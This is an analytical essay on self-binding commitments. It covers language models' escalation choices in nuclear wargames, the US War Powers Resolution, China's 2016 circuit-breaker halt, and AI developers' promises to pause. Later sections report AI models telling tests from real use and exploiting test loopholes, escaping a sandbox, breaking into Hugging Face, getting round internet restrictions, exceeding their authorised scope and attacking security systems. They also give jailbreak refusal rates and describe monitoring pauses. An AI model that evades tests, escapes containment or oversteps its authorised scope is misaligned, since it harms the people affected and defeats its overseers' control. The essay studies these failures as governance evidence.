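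The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions in each. If each decision carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues recorded for any model, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.981³² ≈ 46 percent.

This assumes that the decisions are independent, which they are not, and it still falls well short of 95 percent. The design of the games probably explains the rest of the gap, since each side was trying to win and could see when it was losing.

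Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies, but those policies cannot explain why a model answers the same question differently. A president who received one of those answers could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency alone would not make a model's advice safe, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

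*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) warns against treating such games as evidence about human leaders. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts stay out of the training data. This is a good reason not to predict a president's behaviour from a chatbot's, but it is less of an objection here because the question is how the machine would behave, whatever the cause.

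A more serious limitation is that neither study gave people the same test, so neither can show that models are rasher than leaders. Payne cites an earlier comparison, by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also suggests that calm might not help, because fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and a model has none. The studies also tested particular models, and developers have since replaced several of them. Lowther and McGiffin want software that applies a president's stored choices, not a chatbot that devises its own strategy. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using language models as advisers in a crisis than against Lowther and McGiffin's design, whose main weakness is still the sensors.

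### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposed extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states or, if that was too ambitious, having leaders make separate declarations. In December 2024 the US Congress made it policy, in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command.

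Researchers disagree about how many states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said so "in some form". Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no such pledge, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France. The two groups of researchers may be applying different standards to the same vague statements. Disagreement over whether a government has made a promise will make it hard to accuse that government of breaking it.

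The promises also leave "human control" undefined. Most of them would be satisfied by an officer with one screen, thirty seconds to decide, and orders to confirm whatever the screen shows. *AI and Nuclear Command*, in the November 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine, argues that agreements between states must turn the principle into operational safeguards. At a minimum, the person deciding would need some information that did not pass through the machine, enough time to consider it, and the freedom to refuse. Inspectors would find these conditions much harder to verify than the number of people in a bunker.

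Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding treaty that each member would also write into its own law, although they think compliance might be impossible to verify. A state that broke a formal promise would at least face greater consequences. They also recommend threatening sanctions against any state caught building an automatic system, and strengthening forces that can survive a first strike.

### When the leader is the danger

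All these commitments assume that a person is safer than a machine. That is reasonable if the danger is a faulty sensor, but not if the danger is the person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, quoted in War on the Rocks, advisers must pass on and carry out the order, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. Section 1638 protects the human action of carrying out the president's decision, so a president who orders an attack in a rage fully complies with it.

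An automatic launch system would not restrain a rash president, because he could still give the order by hand. It would be more useful to have a system that blocked any launch order unless sensors had detected nuclear explosions on the country's own territory or a second official had entered a separate code. This would be fail-safe, since a broken sensor or a missing official would leave the missiles in their silos. The Soviet "missile attack" signal worked similarly but less strictly, since staff could generate it by hand.

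Such a lock would rule out a quick launch on warning, so the country would need weapons and communications that could survive a first strike. An enemy might try to kill the second official or blind the sensors. A president who could dismiss the official and appoint a loyal one would soon decide alone again, so somebody else would have to control the appointment. Neither the agreement between Biden and Xi nor section 1638 requires a second person's consent.

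## Two civilian cases: the US war-powers deadline and China's 2016 trading halt

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who goes to war without Congress's approval to stop after 60 days unless Congress then gives it. Military Times' *A history of the War Powers Resolution* (2026) traces the law to anger over Richard Nixon's operations in Cambodia, which he had at first bombed in secret. Congress passed the resolution over his veto.

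### How the deadline works

Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, sets out the steps:

1. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.

2. A period of 60 days runs from the day he files the report or the day it was due, whichever is earlier. In law, he cannot stop the clock by failing to file.

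3. When the period ends he must stop using the forces, unless Congress has declared war, authorised the operation or extended the deadline.

4. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops' safety requires it while he brings them out. He may not use this time to continue an offensive.

If Congress does nothing, the president has a duty to withdraw US forces, so the law is fail-safe, like the train that stops when the driver lets go. The law also let Congress end a war sooner through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president cannot veto. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes of this kind in an immigration case, and most lawyers now think the provision is invalid.

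The trigger depends on the word "hostilities", which Congress did not define. According to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, the House committee that worked on the bill chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict" and would cover a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" but there is a clear danger of fighting. Two years later the State Department's legal adviser offered a narrower definition, under which American units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire". Presidents' lawyers have generally preferred the narrower definition.

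### What presidents did when the time ran out

Telegraph India's *War Powers Resolution on Iran* notes that Bill Clinton's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days, although the House of Representatives rejected a resolution approving it. Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the campaign anyway by paying for it. The drafters of the 1973 law had tried to prevent this argument by writing that new funding does not count as approval. According to Anderson, the executive branch responds that one Congress cannot limit how a later one gives its consent. The 1973 law is another example of how people who seem to bind themselves are often trying to bind their successors.

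Barack Obama's administration instead argued at the 2011 deadline that its air strikes in Libya were not hostilities, although it had reported them to Congress as hostilities. It said that American forces had a supporting role in a NATO mission, had no troops on the ground, faced little danger and were using limited means, so the fighting was unlikely to escalate. The operation continued, although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a bill stating that the strikes were hostilities.

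Donald Trump's administration extended this argument in 2025. In September it reported a strike on a boat that it accused of smuggling drugs. In November, while strikes continued in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, an unnamed official told the *Washington Post* that they were not hostilities, because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews could not reach any Americans. On this reading, the law limits the danger to American troops and has little to do with how many people they kill, so a president with enough drones might never trigger the deadline.

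A president can also stop and restart the clock by reporting each exchange of fire as a separate event. Ronald Reagan's administration did this during at least ten months of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, and sometimes added that it "considered the matter closed". Joe Biden's administration did much the same with its strikes on Iranian-backed militias between October 2023 and January 2024.

Trump relied far more heavily on this idea in the 2026 war with Iran. American forces attacked on 28 February, Trump reported the attack on 2 March, and the deadline fell on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", saying the two sides had not exchanged fire since he ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. But he told an audience in Florida the same day, "We're in a war". The US Navy had also been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April a destroyer had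 fired on an Iranian-flagged ship, which Marines then seized.

*Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (Everett, 2026) reported on 1 May that the administration planned to reset the clock if fighting resumed. The administration did so in July. *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026) describes a letter telling Congress that hostilities had restarted on 7 July, which the administration took to open a new 60-day period. *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (IANS) reports that Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator, complained at a hearing that a temporary ceasefire let the president extinguish the clock "just at the moment that it becomes legally inconvenient". If a one-week pause is enough to reset the clock, a president could fight for 59 days out of every 66, or 89 percent of the time, and never reach the deadline.

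Even the second period ran out in early September. In late November, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) described the war as ongoing.

### Why the deadline is so hard to enforce

Presidents have claimed that Congress had already consented, that the operation was too small or too safe to count, and that the war had ended. In each case the person bound by the rule judged whether its trigger had been met, just as an AI developer might reword its own promise to pause. The president must also carry out the default action, because nobody else can order the troops home. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, loses his $5,000 because someone else collects it.

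Courts could in principle rule on whether a president has broken the 60-day limit, but they have dismissed earlier lawsuits without deciding that question. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing, the right to sue, because the injury is to Congress as a whole. Judges have also been reluctant to step in when Congress itself has not opposed the president. Soldiers sent to the war have a better claim to standing, but their commanders can end the case by reassigning them, and professional soldiers may fear for their careers. Anderson thinks a suit is less hopeless than it used to be, partly because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that judges should decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs.

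On 23 June 2026 the Senate joined the House in passing a concurrent resolution that directed Trump to withdraw from hostilities with Iran. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* notes that the two chambers had never before both passed a resolution under this part of the law. Trump kept the forces there and later resumed the bombing. Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* reports that further resolutions failed in the Senate, 49 to 50 in September and 48 to 51 in November.

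The 1973 law was supposed to make the president win a majority in Congress for a war. In practice, opponents of the war need two-thirds of both chambers to stop it, because the president can veto a joint resolution that would bind him.

Claiming that a war has ended may even weaken the other checks. Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) reports that some Democrats said Republican leaders could use the May letter as a reason to refuse votes on withdrawal. The argument would be that the US can't withdraw from hostilities that have already ended.

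### What the deadline may still change

Anderson thinks the law still has some effect. Presidents of both parties have tried to appear to comply with it, and he thinks this affects what they do as well as what they write. When the navy began escorting ships through the Strait of Hormuz in May, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the mission temporary and "separate and distinct" from the earlier war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American forces would shoot only if shot at first. An administration that relies on such an argument has some reason to keep the operation consistent with it. Obama's lawyers, for instance, could hardly have kept citing the absence of ground troops in Libya if he had sent some.

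The deadline also gives members of the president's party a respectable reason to oppose him. Susan Collins, a Republican senator, began voting for withdrawal on 30 April and cited the 60-day limit. Such opposition matters most when a president needs something from Congress. In July, Trump was asking for $87.6 billion in extra funding.

However, the evidence for this effect is thin. The ceasefire with Iran began 24 days before the deadline, and the cost of the war and the hope of a settlement explain it at least as well as the deadline does. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* reported that John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, wrote before the deadline that he would not support the war beyond 60 days without approval. But he was not among the Republicans who voted for the concurrent resolutions in June, September or November. Anderson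 conceded in May that nothing would stop Trump from resuming major combat the next day. The law probably affects how presidents describe a war and, at the margin, how they fight it, but it has not reliably ended one.

Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* lists several repairs proposed by Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council. Congress could define "hostilities", shorten the deadline, strengthen the funding cutoff and state who has standing to sue. A definition would make the trigger harder to reinterpret, but the funding cutoff seems more important because the president would need a vote to keep spending, whereas now his opponents need one to stop him. Congress did restrict funds for the bombing of Cambodia in 1973, but the Kosovo opinion shows the risk in relying on money, because the executive branch may treat any funds Congress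 grants as permission to fight. When Murkowski asked Hegseth whether the new funding would count as authorisation, he said he would have to consult the Pentagon's lawyers.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

Chinese regulators chose a trigger that required no interpretation. After a crash in the summer of 2015, they introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that stops all trading when prices move too far, to give investors time to calm down. The trigger was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index rose or fell 5 percent from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7 percent, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

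The rule first applied on Monday 4 January 2016. Shortly after the lunch break, the index's fall reached the 5 percent limit and the exchanges halted trading. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed for the day. On Thursday 7 January, the index fell 5 percent within about a quarter of an hour of the opening. After the halt, the fall reached 7 percent within a minute or two, and the market closed for the day before 10 a.m.

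That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days. The commission said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had produced a "magnet effect". Some investors had sold early as the index neared a limit, and their sales had pushed it there faster.

The timing on 4 January fits this explanation. The first five percentage points of the fall took a little over two hours of trading, and the last two took seven minutes, so prices fell more than seven times as fast in the second stage. But panics often accelerate without such a rule, and investors had other reasons to sell. A manufacturing survey published that morning was weak, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 7 January the central bank also set a lower rate for the yuan.

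The market remained unstable without the circuit breaker. The CSI 300 fell about 5 percent on 11 January and about 6 percent on 26 January. Neither fall reached 7 percent, as one would expect if the rule had made the earlier falls worse, but four bad days are too few to prove that it did.

### Why people hurry before a halt

Consider an investor who would like to sell some shares today but is in no rush. Selling at once, into a falling market, costs him an amount c compared with selling patiently. If trading halts before he has sold, he is stuck with the shares and expects to lose L. If q is the chance of a halt, he should sell at once when

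qL > c, or q > c / L.

Suppose selling at once costs an investor 0.5 percent of his shares' value and being locked in by a halt costs him 5 percent. He sells as soon as he thinks a halt is more than 10 percent likely. His sale lowers the price a little, which makes a halt more likely and pushes other investors past their own thresholds. If the next halt would last until the following day, being locked in might cost him 10 percent, and he would sell once the chance of a halt passed 5 percent.

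Avanidhar Subrahmanyam (1994) made a version of this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. In his model, traders who fear a halt trade earlier, which can make prices more variable and a halt more likely. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Their model also predicts that a price close to the limit is more likely to reach it than it would be to reach the same level in a market without a limit.

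Other theorists have defended halts. In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein (1991) argued that buyers stay away from a crash partly because they cannot tell what price they will pay when their orders go through. A pause gives them time to see how many people want to sell and to make offers. Both effects can occur in the same market, so a halt can calm investors once it begins even though the prospect of it made them panic.

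The United States tested a wider set of limits during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | CSI 300 | S&P 500 |
| First halt | 5 percent, for 15 minutes | 7 percent, for 15 minutes |
| Second halt | 7 percent, for the rest of the day | 13 percent, for 15 minutes |
| Third halt | None | 20 percent, for the rest of the day |
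| Days with a first halt | 2 | 4 |
| Days with a second halt | 2 | 0 |

The American halts came on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. On 16 March the S&P 500 closed about 12 percent down, a percentage point short of the second limit, which it never reached. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four days and concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had not drawn prices towards the limit to any significant degree.

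This is useful evidence against a strong magnet effect, but three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left investors hardly any time to rush ahead of them. The exchanges in the working group were also assessing a rule they run themselves.

The spacing between the thresholds for halting trading may explain much of the contrast with China. After a first halt in New York, the index had to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, which would again last only 15 minutes. In Shanghai, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. The Chinese limits were also low for a market that often moved several percent in a day.

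### From a crowd to a single leader

The US trigger failed because "hostilities" is vague enough for the president to redefine. China's trigger, a 5 percent fall, left no room for redefinition, but investors could see it coming and sell before trading stopped. Making a trigger more precise therefore makes it harder to reinterpret but may encourage people to rush to act before it takes effect. Regulators could reduce the rush by keeping the exact limit secret, but investors would then have to trust that the exchange had set it in advance and not on the day.

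The rush to act before a restraint takes effect depends partly on the fear that others will act first. Each investor in Shanghai sold because he feared that the others would sell before him, and he could not stop them. A president isn't racing anyone else to the deadline, but he might still use more force in the first 60 days because he expects trouble afterwards. None of the wars described here clearly shows a president doing so, but a shorter deadline would strengthen the temptation. Two hostile leaders are closer to the investors' position. If both know that their missiles will be locked in an hour, each has to consider whether the other will fire before then.

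The Chinese exchanges could enforce their rule because every trade went through their computers and investors could not contest a halt. Congress has no such control over the armed forces, which take orders from the president, whom the deadline is meant to restrain.

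## AI developers' promises to pause

Much like a president facing the war-powers deadline, an AI developer that promises to pause judges for itself whether the time to stop has come. Most of these promises are if-then commitments, which tie safeguards or a halt to a stated dangerous capability. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks, the documents that contain such promises, in 2025. Most of this safety work is voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

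### How an if-then commitment works

Since OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of the company's models has reached the framework's highest level. The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

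| Step | OpenAI's rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A written description of what a dangerous model could do | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, approves the reasoning behind it |
| Evaluation | Automated tests with indicative scores fixed in advance, then expert tests if the group wants them | The advisory group, which weighs all the evidence |
| Required safeguard | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, during development as well | The group recommends and the chief executive decides |
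| Halt | At Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive, whom the board can reverse |

The chief executive, or somebody he designates, appoints the members of the advisory group and can decide without them. He can also accept whatever risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Outside management, only the board can reverse his decisions.

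A halt also requires somebody to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. A high score on the automated tests is not enough to trigger one, and if nobody reaches a conclusion, development continues. By contrast, under the War Powers Resolution, a war is at least supposed to end if Congress does not act.

The tests serve the same purpose as satellites and radars in nuclear early warning, and they can miss a real danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

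If-then commitments sometimes lead to action. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. But the companies still released the models, so these cases are evidence that developers will add safeguards but don't show that they will pause.

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

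### Anthropic's pledge and its withdrawal

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own precautions. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

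Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and again in March and May 2025. The May version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", and it left Anthropic to decide what was acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the unilateral pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. It is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for outside review. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, kept the appendix on competitors.

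Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on experience, saying it had learned the policy's benefits and shortcomings over two years.

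The argument from competition needs an extra step, because a company that pauses removes one source of danger even if its rivals carry on. Suppose, for illustration, that two careless developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 0.5 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

1 − 0.98² × 0.995 ≈ 4.4 percent.

If the careful developer stops, the total risk falls to 4.0 percent. The pause backfires only if it makes the other two more dangerous, perhaps because the careful company loses its influence on how the industry behaves. A small increase would be enough. If each rival's risk rose from 2 to 2.3 percent, the total would be about 4.5 percent, slightly higher than before the pause. If the pause instead led both rivals to cut their risk to 1.5 percent, the total would be 3.0 percent. The case for unilateral pauses therefore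 depends largely on how competitors respond, and there is very little evidence about that.

Critics were more concerned about whether Anthropic had kept its word than about the arithmetic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think the company broke its commitments, and that some of them conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

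*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out in the company's defence that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

Anthropic broke no rule by amending the policy, because it had openly kept the power to do so. But competition is the main reason a developer would want to skip a safeguard, so a promise that lapses under competition fails just when it is needed.

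### How companies reword their frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

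One of the scoring standards is that a company should commit to pausing when it cannot achieve the controls it requires. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written policies rather than conduct, and they go out of date quickly. Anthropic, for example, earned first place while its pledge to pause was still in force.

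Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how such documents change. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks, split them into individual commitments and compared 710 of these across twelve pairs of successive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the trigger, the strength of the obligation or the consequence. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's account of the revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction.

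| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 44 of 79 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 of 86 |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24 of 42 |

Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and the companies did not fully announce 252 of them, or 64 percent. For about half of the 252, they named the general kind of commitment that had changed. They did not mention the rest, which made up 30 percent of all material changes.

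Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 percent were weakenings, removals or moves to another document. This figure may overstate the trend, because Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, and left out 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up only about 48 percent of all material changes. However, some of the new commitments may matter less than the existing ones, and a count cannot show which.

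Companies also failed to fully announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. They left similar shares entirely unmentioned, 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. When companies do mention weakenings, they apparently describe them more vaguely.

These results depend heavily on Claude, Anthropic's model family, which helped with the first round of coding and did all the reliability checks. No second person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample and agreed closely with Zhu on whether commitments had become weaker or stronger, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. The finding about direction is therefore more reliable than the one about announcements.

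Anthropic explained the end of its pause pledge at length, but its account of version 3.0 omitted smaller changes, such as the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Companies can also loosen a promise by rewording its trigger, as presidents' lawyers did with "hostilities". Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model "substantially accelerating" AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version of the threshold compared the pace only with "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number or a base period, outsiders will find it much harder to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

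### When Astra reached the threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that it was the first OpenAI model to receive the designation. OpenAI began a limited release of the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

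The evidence for the designation was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model attacked a well-defended web browser, escaped the sandbox meant to contain malicious code, and ran commands on the host computer. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it also found and used two that nobody had reported.

If a model is Critical, the 2025 framework unambiguously requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The main text adds that such a model needs adequate safeguards during development, and that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

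On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold. On 1 September, the company said its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

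Whether this broke the promise depends on how one reads it. In OpenAI's favour, on 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical. By the time it was sure, it had described new controls and put them into effect, so the condition for ending a halt was arguably met before the condition for starting one. The wording also favours OpenAI, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard that it writes itself.

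However, OpenAI had nearly sixteen months to write a Critical standard and did much of the work after the alarm. Its three posts do not cite a revised framework or mention the advisory group or the board, and on 18 August it still described the revision as something to come. OpenAI probably kept to the letter of its promise to halt, but it did not do what it had said it expected to do first. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

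It is just as hard to say whether the safeguards were adequate for release. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, somebody who made ten would get past the model at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent.

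The real figure should be lower, because OpenAI also runs separate classifiers to detect abuse, applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts and reserves the most advanced cyber functions for a group of testers. OpenAI tested whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These are real improvements, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so no result could have shown that the safeguards fell short.

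The rule OpenAI published in December 2023 was easier to check. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company would score each model's risk a second time with safeguards in place, continue developing only models that then scored "high" or below, and release only those that scored "medium" or below. In 2025 OpenAI abandoned this second round of capability tests as flawed and chose to assess each safeguard separately. The new method may be better engineering, but it relies on judgment instead of a score.

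### Pauses that no rule required

In the summer of 2026, an accident led OpenAI to stop more work than its capability thresholds did. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then halted many experiments and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release.

Further stoppages followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

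| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | Prior rule or fresh judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | Fresh judgment |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | The attack and early evidence about Astra | Fresh judgment |
| Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Prior rule, loosely applied |
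| Its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Need for safer training conditions and more evidence of good behaviour | Fresh judgment |
| Other training and tool use for its most capable models, September | Agent got round internet restrictions | Fresh judgment |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Partly a prior rule |

The framework's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, but most of these pauses followed a model's actions. If there was evidence that safeguards were failing, OpenAI had promised only to check the information and review the safeguards. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is closer to the rules, since the framework bars the release of a High or Critical model without adequate protection against the model's own misconduct, although OpenAI decides what is adequate.

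This is a fair argument for judgment over rules. Nobody writing the framework in 2025 foresaw an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and managers who waited for a capability threshold would have kept training. The pauses were also expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors.

But OpenAI was free to choose when each pause began and ended. A rival deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on a pause that another company may or may not choose, so deciding case by case does nothing about the competition that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. The managers also acted after an attack had embarrassed them in public. They might not do the same over a private test result just before a competitor's release.

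That summer's events led OpenAI to adopt a more automatic rule. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule requires a pause when staff are in doubt, whereas the framework lets development continue when a model's capability is in doubt. The stricter default is practical for OpenAI because needlessly pausing one training run is far less disruptive than needlessly halting a whole model.

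### What would make a promise binding

A penalty for breaking a promise has to exceed the gain, as in Schelling's house sale. If a company gains G by breaking the promise and has a chance d of being caught and fined, the fine F deters it only if

F > G / d.

Suppose releasing a model early is worth $100 million to a company and the chance of a fine is one half. The fine would then have to exceed $200 million to deter the release. California's law on frontier AI caps the fine at $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

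A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, the Californian law requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to include a changelog with each update and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. These rules concern whether a company keeps its current promise, but they allow it to replace that promise with a weaker one.

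Zhu wants companies to list every material change to their promises and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. This would reveal when a company weakened a promise but would not prevent it from doing so. A law could let companies strengthen a promise immediately but make them wait a year before weakening it, so that they could not change a threshold when a model was only weeks from crossing it. Unlike private arrangements, a law can also bind competitors at the same time.

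Companies may respond by keeping their strongest promises out of the documents that regulators read. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules. Internally, the company still relies on its Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt and includes practices that go beyond the law. A court might have to decide which document is legally binding.

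A contract could impose a larger penalty than the Californian fine. A developer might deposit several billion dollars and forfeit the money if it trains a model past a threshold without agreed safeguards. As with Schelling's bet, whoever stands to receive the money might release the developer from the contract for a small sum, so the developer would need a third party known for refusing such deals. A cloud company that had agreed to cut off computing power would be a poor choice, since it would lose a customer.

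The contract would also need a precise trigger, which would have the same drawback as China's circuit breaker. A developer that saw its test scores nearing the limit might rush out a release before reaching it, or test less often.

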